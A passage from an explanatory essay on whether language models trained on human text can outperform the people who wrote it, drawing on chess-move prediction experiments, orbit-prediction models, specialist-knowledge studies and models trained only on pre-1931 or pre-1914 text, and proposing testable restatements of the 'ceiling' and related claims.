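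Each model then played 300 games against three levels of the engine Stockfish, whose Lichess ratings the researchers had estimated. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. At a temperature of 0.001, where the software almost always outputs the most likely character, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. At a temperature of 1, neither was better than the best players in its training games. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 was not better than the best players in its training games at any temperature.

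A player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95% of the points, so the first model was far better than anyone whose games it was trained on. For chess, this refutes the ceiling claim. The no-ceiling claim does little to explain the result, because the games list the moves in the order people made them, and predicting such a text doesn't reward playing better than the players. The improvement came after training, from the way the software used the model's probabilities.

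### Why taking the likeliest move helps

Zhang and colleagues proved that sampling at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best producer if every player is equally likely to have made the move in any given position. Suppose there are k players, and player i makes move y in position x with probability fᵢ(y|x). The model with the lowest possible log loss gives each move the average of these probabilities:

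f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x).

Drawing a move from this average is the same as picking a player at random and copying what that player would do. If R stands for the average quality of a player's moves, such as the chance of winning they lead to, then

R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ the largest R(fᵢ),

because an average can't be larger than the largest number in it. The proof assumes unlimited data and a perfect predictor, so better prediction wouldn't change the result.

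Lowering the sampling temperature changes how well a model plays. Suppose a player finds the best of 30 legal moves 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 29 at random. A perfect predictor of that player assigns the best move a probability of 60% and each of the others about 1.4%. At a temperature of 1, it plays the best move as often as the player does, but at a temperature of 0 it always chooses the most likely move, so it plays the best move every time.

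The player doesn't have to be good. Someone who finds the best move only 10% of the time, and otherwise chooses at random among the wrong moves, makes each particular mistake about 3% of the time, so the best move is still the most likely one. The example also works with just one player, whereas with many players, always choosing the most likely move amounts to taking a vote among them.

A majority vote goes wrong when most voters make the same mistake. If 55% of players fall into a trap, a model that plays each move as often as they do avoids the trap 45% of the time, but a model that always plays the most likely move falls into it every time. Zhang and colleagues think this is roughly why their third model failed. Random errors may explain the difference between players rated 1000 and 1500, but they don't explain the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000.

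In support, the researchers found that moves in common positions varied less in the higher-rated groups' games. This evidence is indirect. Most middlegame positions occur only once, so they could measure variety mainly in openings and endgames. Higher-rated players may also agree more because more of them have found the good move.

Lowering the temperature helped mostly in a few positions. According to Stockfish's evaluations, it raised the first model's chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. The model's moves matched Stockfish's first choice 30% of the time, up from 23%. Weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, so a model that avoids most blunders can win many more games.

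Zhang and colleagues warn that their result isn't evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could. Removing errors brings out good moves that the players already made fairly often. Most positions after about the fifteenth move are new, however, so the model has to predict what players like these would do there, rather than just count the moves they made in the past.

### Maia and the distance to the engines

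*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes Maia, an earlier family of nine models built to predict human chess moves. Each model learned from 12 million Lichess games between players in one 100-point rating band, with bands ranging from 1100 to 1900, and outputs the move it assigns the highest probability.

The Maia models also play better than the people they learned from. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* compares playing the 1100 model to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose mistakes tend to average out. The 1100 model's Lichess page has shown a rating of 1582 in slow games. Lichess rates each speed of game separately, so the comparison with 1100 is rough, but the result fits what Zhang and colleagues found with a different kind of network.

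The table shows how often some of the models and two engines correctly predicted human moves. Both engines are much stronger than any of the players. Leela is an open-source engine that learned by playing against itself.

| Predictor | Players it predicted best | Correct moves for those players |
|---|---|---|
| Maia trained on 1100-rated players | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia trained on 1500-rated players | 1700 | 52.2% |
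| Maia trained on 1900-rated players | 1900 | 52.9% |
| Strongest version of Leela tested | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Stockfish, searching 15 moves deep | 1900 | 41.1% |

Every Maia model predicted the moves of players in every rating band from 1100 to 1900 better than any of the engines did. Even the model trained on 1100-rated players predicted the moves of 1900-rated players better than engines that would easily beat them. Searching ahead is a large part of what makes engines strong, but it made Maia's predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. So a better predictor of chess moves can be a much worse chess player. This counts against a loose version of the necessity claim, though nobody knows how close any of these models is to the entropy floor.

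titotal, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, predicted that Stockfish would crush a GPT trained only on human games, and the results so far are consistent with that. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg note that 12 million games of self-play are enough to take Leela from random moves to a superhuman rating of 3000. Each Maia model learned from the same number of games, with a network based on the same design, and fell far short of that rating. Leela also searches ahead when it plays, so the training games are not the only difference.

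*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) allows a similar comparison with newer networks because it used one design both to predict human moves and to play well. A version with 79 million parameters, trained on human games, predicted 57.1% of human moves, a record. Trained on engine games and built into Leela, the design raised Leela's rating by more than 100 points and helped it beat Stockfish in tournaments. The design itself therefore doesn't keep a model that predicts people from playing well.

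These experiments test a weaker model than titotal had in mind, because the networks are small and most of the players are amateurs. They also show that titotal can be right about engines while the ceiling claim is wrong. A model that learns from players rated up to 1000 and then plays at 1500 is better than those players, even though Stockfish would beat it every time.

### What a model can learn from many specialists

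The proof about temperature assumes that every producer is equally likely to have written about any given question. In real text, lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's, so each gets 60% on a test with equal numbers of both. If they write equally often about both fields, a model that copies them at a temperature of 1 also gets 60%. But if 90% of the text on each field comes from the specialist, the model gets

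0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%.

It beats both writers without lowering the temperature, because in each field it mostly copies the one who knows the answer.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with invented facts about fictional people and places, so that the models couldn't already know the answers. Simulated experts wrote short paragraphs of these facts, and the researchers first had each expert make random errors. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, GPT-2 learned to answer more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

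They then gave each expert a speciality, so that it knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote mostly about those. With enough experts, the model answered almost every question correctly. This is good evidence that a model can know more than any one of its writers, though each answer was one that some writer knew.

A harder test used questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know which town a person was born in and another which country the town is in, while nobody knows the person's country of birth. A one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which names tend to occur together. Rewording the facts in several ways raised its accuracy to 37%. When the model wrote down the intermediate fact first, its accuracy rose above 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this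 step splits the question into two, each of which some expert could answer.

The models combined specialists' knowledge, but joining two facts in a single step was much harder than recalling either one. The researchers say that their account of how models surpass their sources doesn't cover the discovery of new skills. Planetary orbits come closer to testing such discovery, because the data follow a law that never appears in the text.

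### An orbit model without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems with Newton's laws and wrote the positions of the planets as text. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. The model was very accurate, even for solar systems it had never seen. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a program that repeated the planet's last position.

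The researchers then asked whether the model had learned Newtonian mechanics or just how orbits look. In Newton's theory, a planet's future depends only on its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Someone who understands this and learns a new fact about one planet will expect it to hold for another planet in nearly the same state. The researchers looked for the same habit in the model:

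1. They invented a quantity that can be calculated from the state, and trained the model further on 100 examples of it.
2. They had the model predict this quantity for other orbits.
3. They repeated this with 100 sets of examples and checked whether orbits in similar states got similar predictions.
4. They compared the results with those of a simpler system that received the state directly.

This test is called an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalize from a few examples in one way rather than another. The transformer did badly, often giving similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

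It also failed to learn the force between a planet and its sun, which by Newton's law is proportional to

m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. After training the model to predict this force, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to match its predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance plays no part. The system that received the state directly recovered Newton's law every time.

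Vafa and colleagues found something similar in models of the board game Othello that almost always predicted legal moves. When they trained a model further to reconstruct the board, its boards often had pieces in the wrong places but allowed the same legal moves as the real board. The model had kept the information needed to predict the next move but lost other information about the position.

The researchers also ran a small test on three general language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions and ten values of the force, without being told that the values were forces. Most of its predictions for the remaining values were poor. All three models are now old. They could have learned Newton's law from textbooks in their training data, so the test measured whether they would use it where it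 applied.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to several choices in how Vafa and colleagues had set up the training. First, they had divided each position coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The model had to learn from the data that interval 3,500 lies next to interval 3,501. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly, so it couldn't calculate distances reliably.

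Using ordinary numbers for the coordinates solved that problem but caused small errors to build up when the model predicted each position from its own earlier predictions. Eventually the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding small random errors to the past positions during training made the model less sensitive to its own errors.

Even then, a model that could see 100 past positions didn't represent forces accurately, but simple probes of its internal state could read off the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly. It had learned something like Kepler's description, in which a planet follows an ellipse, and could predict the next position by continuing the curve.

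When the researchers let the model see only the last two positions, it represented the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough for Newton's method, because over a short time Δt the next position is roughly

2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

In the simulation, the time step Δt is 0.2 and a planet at distance 1 accelerates towards the sun at 1. If the planet is on a circular orbit and has moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0), continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull moves it inward by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. A model given only two positions needs something like this calculation to predict the next one, while a model given 100 can fit an ellipse to them.

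The model with the longer history learned Kepler's ellipses, and it predicted more accurately than the model that learned Newton's forces. Someone who wanted the lowest loss would have chosen the first model. So a model's accuracy on one kind of data is poor evidence that it has found the most general law behind that data. Newton's law also explains falling apples and tides, but that doesn't help a model that only predicts orbits.

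The result still supports the idea that a model can find a law that the people who produced its data missed. Brahe didn't know that planets move in ellipses, and this model learned to represent ellipses just by predicting positions. But it learned from many clean, simulated orbits, and the researchers had to know which quantities to look for inside it. They also used a different test from Vafa and colleagues, and finding the force inside the model doesn't show that the model would use it correctly on a new task.

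### Asking what a wiser person would do

Sutskever told Patel that a good enough model could learn from ordinary people how their characteristics affect what they do, and then infer how a wiser person who doesn't exist would act.

Some chess models take a player's rating as an input, which makes the idea precise. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a single model trained on 169 million games that predicts moves for players of different ratings. Suppose that in one position, the best move is played by 20% of players rated 1100, 40% of those rated 1500 and 60% of those rated 1900. A model could continue the trend and give that move a probability of 80% for a player rated 2300, even if its training data included no games by players rated that high. But if the best move is a sacrifice that nobody rated below 2000 plays, all three figures are zero and the model has no trend to continue. That may be why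 Sutskever didn't expect the method to work indefinitely.

Maia-2 plays better moves when its rating setting is raised within the range of real players. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest setting and finds the best move at higher ones. It chose the best move in 14% of these positions at settings below 1200 and in 89% at settings from 1800 to 1999. The researchers chose positions where the setting made a difference, so these figures exaggerate its usual effect. Maia-2 had also trained on games by strong players, so it didn't have to extrapolate from weaker players' games.

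The real test is to give a model a rating higher than that of anyone in its training games. Monroe and colleagues' models of human moves would allow this, because they represent a rating as a mixture of two learned sets of numbers, one for a rating of 0 and one for 5000. The strongest people are rated about 3000, so entering 4000 would request the moves of a player better than any human. Games played at that setting would show whether the model plays better or just strangely.

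The idea is harder to apply to ordinary text, because writing carries no rating. A novelist writes the words of a genius in a novel, so predicting them well means predicting how novelists imagine geniuses. A model asked for a wiser person's advice may likewise produce what writers imagine such a person would say. It might do better if it learned from many real writers what distinguishes good advice from bad, but whether it would generalize this way is uncertain. None of these chess experiments shows a model surpassing the players it learned from by simulating a better one.

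### Thinking in order to predict people, or by predicting them

In his comments on Yudkowsky's post, Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what people write, or as a result of predicting it. In the first case, the model works out something about the world and uses that to predict the text. In the second, it predicts the steps a person would write while reasoning, and those steps lead it to a good answer for the same reason they lead people to one.

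Christiano proposed asking a model to predict how a news story will turn out, and separately asking it to predict a person thinking step by step about what will happen next. If the second method gives better forecasts, a significant part of the model's ability comes from predicting people's reasoning.

Christiano expected each method to be better in some ways. A model has a lot of unspoken knowledge about news stories that people lack, but he thought copying human reasoning would be more useful for most economically valuable work. A model that predicted almost perfectly would have almost no use for copying people's steps, but he expected AI to transform the world well before any model got that far.

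How a model could surpass its writers depends on whether it imitates their reasoning. If it gets its best results that way, it may share their blind spots, though it can reason faster, for longer and with knowledge from more fields. If it instead works things out in order to predict people, it doesn't have to use human methods.

Jiao and colleagues found some evidence that a model can hold knowledge in order to predict. They trained simple probes to read 172 chess concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat, from Maia-2's internal state. The probes were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy hardly changed with the player rating Maia-2 was set to predict. Even when Maia-2 was predicting a weak player's blunder, it represented the threat that the player would miss.

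The researchers then retrained only the last layer of the network, which holds 8% of its parameters and turns the internal state into a move. At the lowest rating settings, the share of best moves on new positions from the same collection rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. So even when the model predicted a bad move, the rest of the network held most of the information needed to find the best one. This resembles Yudkowsky's actress, who can play a character's mistakes without being as prone to them. The result doesn't show a model surpassing its producers, because the new last layer learned moves that Maia-2 already finds at its highest setting.

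The model that Abreu and colleagues tested on two-step questions, however, did much better when it wrote out the intermediate fact, as a person might, than when it had to answer at once. So written reasoning can let a model do things it can't do when it answers at once, even if it has learned all the facts involved.

Neither experiment makes the comparison Christiano proposed, which requires a language model trained only to predict text, tested on questions about events after its training text ends. Using the leading models of 2026 would give a misleading result, because post-training with rewards has taught them to reason in ways that people may never have written down.

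### What the mathematical discoveries of 2026 show

In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Nobody had written these proofs, so the systems can't have copied them. If the ceiling claim means that no system built on human text can do better than that text's writers, these proofs refute it for mathematics.

These results don't show that predicting human text was enough, because developers had also rewarded the models for correct answers and let them reason at length. Chess shows how misleading it can be to credit prediction with the results of a different kind of training. Leela, which plays at a superhuman level, uses a network related to those of the Maia models, but only the Maia models were trained just to predict human moves. Someone who saw only Leela's games, and heard that a similar network had learned from human players, would greatly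 overestimate how well Maia plays.

Checking can also make a system much better than the model inside it. Suppose a model writes a correct proof of some theorem once in 1,000 tries. On its own it is nearly useless, but if it makes 5,000 independent tries and a program checks each one, the chance of at least one correct proof is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 99.3%.

The model still has to supply the proof, and one chance in 1,000 is far better than random typing would achieve. So the discoveries are evidence of what the models had learned, but they don't show how much of it came from predicting text and how much from rewards. To find out, researchers could give the same model, before its post-training, the same number of tries and the same proof checker, and count the theorems it proves.

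These discoveries also don't refute Silver and Sutton's version of the ceiling claim, which is about imitation alone. The chess models achieved much less, but they are better evidence against a strict ceiling on imitation because they were trained only to predict what people did.

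## Why vague terms make the claims hard to test, and how to restate them

The chess experiment could refute a strict ceiling because the researchers had specified everything the claim depends on. They knew which games the model had trained on, how strong the players were, how the software picked each move and how to rate the result. People arguing about language models usually leave some of these details unspecified, so after a surprising result they can choose whichever details save their claim.

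### Six things the claims leave out

"Human text" can refer to different sets of data, so someone who doesn't specify which one they mean can switch between them when an example counts against their claim. Yudkowsky asked about predicting "all the text on the Internet", which includes hashes and newly factored numbers, while titotal had in mind a model trained only on human chess games. Predicting the internet rewards some abilities that its writers lacked, but predicting chess moves in the order people played them may not.

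Sutskever said that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality behind it, but "well" doesn't specify how low the loss has to be. In the Brahe example, If Anyone Builds It describes an AI that trains until it gets "better and better and better" at predicting the astronomer's notes, and so has every reason to develop insights Brahe lacked. The page gives no level of accuracy at which those insights should appear. The orbit model that failed to use Newton's law was already very accurate, but a supporter could say that it needed to be more accurate still, and say the same about every later model.

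People also disagree about whose intelligence sets the limit. Yudkowsky's opening question mentions both human intelligence in general and the smartest person who ever wrote on the internet. A commenter in a similar discussion had once expected models to stop at the level of the median human. Kulveit considered all of humanity, dividing up the work, as the producer of the text. If a model beats the median doctor but not the best one, that refutes the median limit but not the others.

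The choice of test matters just as much. In *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (Carpenter, 2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Carpenter mentions hearing many people say their dog is more intelligent than ChatGPT. A commenter on the post cites a report that gave ChatGPT an IQ of 155, higher than that of 99.9% of people. The two sides judge intelligence by different tests, so no score on one side's test would persuade the other.

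A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tested whether a model trained on text from before 1931 could write computer programs after seeing a few examples. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct. A model with a 2% chance of success on each attempt would solve a problem 87% of the time by this measure, so people can disagree about whether such a model can program. In *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, Sloan (2026) concluded from the talkie results that the model can't really learn to program.

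Finally, people often credit or blame prediction for the effects of other training. *If Anyone Builds It* uses AlphaGo as evidence that a system trained on human data can surpass people, but AlphaGo also learned by playing against itself and searched ahead during games. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) makes the opposite mistake when it says that next-token prediction and human feedback together train models to smooth away "weirdness" in favour of the consensus. Prediction alone doesn't do that. If 2% of papers on some question defend an odd theory, the model with the lowest loss gives that theory a 2% probability. Training on human ratings or sampling at a low temperature could then remove it.

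### Did Yudkowsky defend a weaker claim than he made?

A reader who reviewed Yudkowsky's post for LessWrong called it a motte-and-bailey, an argument in which the speaker makes a bold claim (the bailey) but defends a more modest one (the motte) when someone objects.

The reader found two examples in the post. First, Yudkowsky writes in the title and last line that GPTs are predictors and not imitators, and the last line adds that they aren't simulators either. (On the simulator view, a model learns how texts unfold and can play out many different characters.) But in the body he argues only that GPTs are trained on a prediction task. Second, he calls that task harder than being a human in the post, whereas in the comments he defended the claim that being human isn't enough to solve it.

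The complaint about the title is fair, because a training task doesn't determine how the finished system works. A model trained to predict could still do so largely by imitating. Yudkowsky has a better defence on the second point. His post grew out of Twitter replies to people who think imitation sets a limit, and the modest claim is enough to answer them.

However, the post later uses the bold version. It argues that because GPT's task is different from and harder than being a human, it would be surprising if GPTs thought like humans. The reader pointed out that a difference between the tasks would support this conclusion whichever task was harder. So "harder" adds only the impression that GPTs face a superhuman challenge and must be meeting it.

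The same reader thought in 2024 that the question was becoming academic, because developers no longer trained models only to predict human text.

### When the standard rises after each success

The claim that models "merely imitate" people also becomes untestable if its supporters raise the standard for intelligence whenever a model meets it. Carpenter doubts that anyone in 1974 would have said that something could play chess without being intelligent. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, people said that chess was just a game with clear rules and a finite number of positions. After IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, they dismissed the win as a parlour trick.

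Carpenter then looked at a 2021 magazine article that listed four things AI could not do: use common sense, keep learning after training, understand cause and effect, and reason ethically. In 2024, he thought ChatGPT got most of the common-sense questions right and was probably good enough at cause and effect to meet the article's objection. It still could not retain what it learned in a conversation. He expected the article's author to remain unconvinced even if a system managed all four.

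RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) proposed scientific discovery as a better test. If a model made an original prediction about an important phenomenon and a laboratory confirmed it, people would find it hard to deny that the model had some form of intelligence. But according to the commentary, an indisputable example is unlikely to come soon, and the dispute will last for years because scientists don't agree on what counts as "novel" or "useful".

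In mathematics, it came within 18 months. *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (Humphries, 2026) lists the solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis among the results of a few weeks. Both problems had been famous for decades, so the answers were clearly important to mathematicians.

Some writers now set the standard for intelligence at producing new physical theories. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) gives the example of Max Planck. In 1900, measurements contradicted a prediction of classical physics, and Planck had to propose a physical possibility that the old theory did not contain. The paper also reports a similar argument by Zahavy, that Einstein had no decisive conflict with the data to explain when he began work on general relativity, so compressing the data would not have led him to the theory.

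This standard is higher than chess, but critics did not raise it in response to the proofs, because it was described before any model had met it. In June 2025, RAND had already contrasted difficult computations with new concepts, such as natural selection and curved spacetime, and called a new concept the more conclusive evidence.

Changing a test can be reasonable even after a machine passes it. People thought chess required intelligence because everyone they knew who played it well was intelligent in other ways. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play well by searching through moves, so chess was a worse test of intelligence than they had believed. But anyone who abandons a test should admit that their prediction failed and say which result would change their mind next.

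The Planck test has a different weakness as evidence for the ceiling claim. Nearly every physicist who wrote before 1900 also failed to think of Planck's hypothesis, so a model that fails the test may still be better at physics than almost all the people whose text it learned from.

### What a loose definition is good for

People use many words successfully without defining them exactly. Carpenter's example is "water". Nobody can say how much mineral matter water may contain before it becomes mud. English speakers used the word long before anyone knew water's chemistry, and adjusted its meaning as they learned more. "Intelligent" is also older than computers, and Carpenter thinks its users can reasonably decide what it should cover now that machines do some things only people used to do.

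Defining a term strictly too early can also focus attention on the wrong thing. If psychologists in 1974 had defined intelligence as skill at chess, Deep Blue would have counted as the most intelligent thing on Earth in 1997. Because they left the word vague, they were free to notice what Deep Blue lacked.

This works as long as people agree about the cases in front of them. Someone who asks for water at dinner doesn't need to specify a limit on its mineral content, but an engineer deciding whether a town can drink from a lake does. The ceiling, necessity and attainment claims also need a measure, because they all compare two levels of intelligence. Borderline cases are also common with language models, because a model may be far above people at some tasks and far below them at others. Carpenter himself says that a fixed definition would be convenient for benchmarking.

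People can use "intelligence" loosely in conversation and still agree on a measure for a particular claim, without agreeing that the measure captures everything they mean by the word.

### A form that a result could contradict

Filling in the six gaps gives a sentence of this form:

A model trained only on text T to a loss of L and used in manner M will score at least S on test Q, where the writers of T score P.

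The word "only" excludes later training. M covers the prompt, the temperature, the number of attempts, the computing time and any tools. Anyone making the claim has to specify whether P is the average producer's score, the best producer's score or the score of a group working together.

The weakest chess model was trained on games by Lichess players rated up to 1000. At a temperature of 0.001, it reached a rating of about 1500 in games against Stockfish. At a temperature of 1, it did not outperform the best of those players, so the claim that a model cannot outperform the people it learned from would have passed this test if restricted to that setting.

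The table restates the three claims that experiments can test.

| Claim | Restatement | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | However low L is and whatever M is, a model trained only on T scores no higher than P on Q | One model that scores above P |
| Necessity | Any system that reaches loss L on T, however people made it, scores at least P on Q | One system that reaches L and scores below P |
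| Attainment | A named model trained only on T and used in manner M scores at least P on Q | A score clearly below P for that model |

After the chess result, a defender of the ceiling claim can still say that no such model will surpass its writers at medical diagnosis, for example. That claim is legitimate but narrower than a ceiling on intelligence in general, and its defender has to name the test of diagnosis before seeing the scores.

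The necessity claim is hard to test because it is hard to choose L. If L is the loss that people themselves reach on web pages, GPT-2 small refutes the claim for any Q that measures coherent writing. If L is the entropy floor, nobody can tell whether a model has reached it on internet text, because nobody knows its value. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating the text from a program whose probabilities they know. For real text, they can define L relative to a named model's loss on the same passages.

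To be testable, the attainment claim has to name a model, or at least a date and a maximum model size, because no number of failures could refute the claim that "some model will eventually score above P."

The no-ceiling claim doesn't fit this form because it contains no S for a model to reach. It is about what the training objective rewards. In the same notation, the claim is that for some T, a system better at Q than the producers of T would have a lower loss than one only as good as they are. The calculation with the ammonia reports proves this, because the doctor's own guesses have a higher average loss than the true frequencies. If a model trained on such reports never surpassed the doctor, training would have failed, but the calculation would still be correct. Refuting the claim would require finding a mistake in the calculation or showing that training doesn't use log loss.

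### Leaked answers and models from the past

A model can score well on a test because it has read the answers, even if the exact question was not in its training text. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) uses the example of whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. A model trained on text from 2024 may have read about the recession or its effects, and can then recall the outcome instead of forecasting it.

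*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a current model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge, especially when that knowledge bears on the question only indirectly. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) describes research that found developers' stated cutoff dates often don't match what their models know.

The alternative is to train a new model only on old text. In his talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Owain Evans proposed doing this to test invention. Researchers could see whether a model trained on text up to 1989 can reinvent the web or quantum computing, and whether one trained on text up to 1600 can find Newton's laws. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes an early example, GPT-1914, which was trained on books published between 1880 and 1914. The paper calls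 this the only method guaranteed to be free of later ideas, though the small model wrote less fluently and cogently than the real authors.

The guarantee holds only if the old text contains no later information. Evans thought some leakage was unavoidable, because people choose which documents to keep based on what they later care about. For example, a library is more likely to have kept the early papers of a physicist who became famous. Researchers have since found more obvious leaks.

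Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They also trained a twin on the modern web, using the same design and amount of computation. The two differ only in their training text, so comparing them isolates the effect of T. They performed similarly on basic language and number tasks, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed about half of the overall gap.

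Part of the remaining gap may come from transcription errors. Software transcribed the old pages from scans and garbled many of them. In a controlled test, models trained on such transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on versions typed by people. Simple cleaning raised their efficiency to 70%.

On the programming test, talkie did far worse than models trained on the web, though the pre-1931 models improved slowly as they grew. Talkie's correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the most interesting case, it was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues suggest that this shows some understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a model that makes small random edits to the examples could also find that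 change in 100 attempts.

The leaks in talkie were obvious. An earlier version correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version could give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, measured leakage more systematically. They trained TypewriterLM, with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. They tested it and four other families of historical models on 1,744 events from 1700 to 2025. An answer had to include the year and a correct fact about the event that wasn't in the question.

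| Model | Last year of text | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, after post-training | 1930 | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM, best version | 1913 | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-1900, after post-training | 1900 | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last column may understate the leakage, because a model that recalls little of its training text will also recall little of what leaked into it. TypewriterLM recalled only about one in sixteen of the events it should have been able to recall. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, the single later event it got right suggests that about sixteen were in its training text, over 1% of those tested. One event is far too few for a precise estimate, and a larger model trained on the same text would probably recall more leaked events.

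Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, one about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and one about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a library catalogue that dated journals by the year the series began. As a result, the filter let in volumes printed decades later.

The wording of a test can also hide what a historical model can do. When the researchers rewrote a modern test of common sense in 1800s prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. Q therefore has to use language natural to both the model and its producers.

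GPT-1900 comes closest to a test of later discoveries. Its developer, Michael Hla, gave it evidence for the photoelectric effect, radioactive decay and other phenomena that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, and had it reason about why the old theory failed. One version scored 0.58 on his physics test, according to its model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*. But this version had been trained by reinforcement learning on that kind of problem, and the card reports its score from the training step where it peaked, which tends to inflate the result.

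Some of the text was also too recent. According to the card *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the model behind Hla's physics experiments was trained further on physics texts from before 1905, and by then Planck had published his hypothesis. According to another card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model includes some data from after 1900, so Hla made a stricter version. The score of 0.58 can't show that a model rediscovered twentieth-century physics from nineteenth-century text.

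*Autonomous Discovery of Particle Physics Theories from Experimental Data* (Alexander, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment that used measurements instead of text. The researchers gave a small transformer called Albert data only from an older particle collider, which contained no direct evidence of the top quark. Albert inferred that the particle had to exist and predicted its mass as 178.9 ± 5.0 GeV, which agrees with modern measurements. The inference is impressive, but the researchers had supplied a grammar for writing theories in terms of symmetries, particles and interactions, concepts that physicists developed by finding out what works. Physicists had also estimated the top quark's mass from such data before they detected the particle in 1995. The experiment is therefore a weak test of the ceiling claim, and because it didn't use text, it doesn't test what a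 model can learn from human writing.

Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether models can arrive at inventions made after the models' training cutoff, such as the helicopter Sikorsky patented in 1935 and Turing's 1936 account of computing machines. They don't report any attempts. They also quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asking whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity as Einstein did in 1915.

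Success on Hassabis's test would be remarkable, but it would not refute every claimed ceiling. Einstein had published special relativity and his first ideas about gravity by 1911, so he would be one of the producers of T. A model that found general relativity would surpass nearly all of those producers and equal the best one. A model that failed to find it would have the same result as every physicist of 1911 except Einstein.

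P is a problem in all of these experiments because the producers are dead. Sloan's assumption that a smart person from the 1930s could easily learn to program is very plausible, but Sloan is imagining someone with time to study and practise, while talkie had only a few examples in its prompt to continue from. A fairer comparison would give people today who have never programmed the same examples and no lessons.

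Tests can avoid leaks without going back in time. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) sets its questions in invented worlds with their own physics, and its researchers registered their tests in advance. No training text can contain the answers, though a model may have learned general methods from physics textbooks.

### Removing the other confounders

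The simplest way to exclude the effects of post-training is to test a model that hasn't had any. But such a model may have learned an answer and still not give it, because it has only been trained to continue text. In Luo and colleagues' test, talkie recalled 2.9% of the earlier events before post-training and 34.5% afterwards. The gain probably came more from learning to answer questions than from learning history.

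It can also bring in modern knowledge and habits. Levine and colleagues used a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to rate talkie's answers during training, and one version ended up writing bulleted lists like those on a modern website. To limit this, Luo and colleagues built the answers in their training examples almost entirely from words in the old source texts, though a current model, Claude Opus, wrote the first thousand questions.

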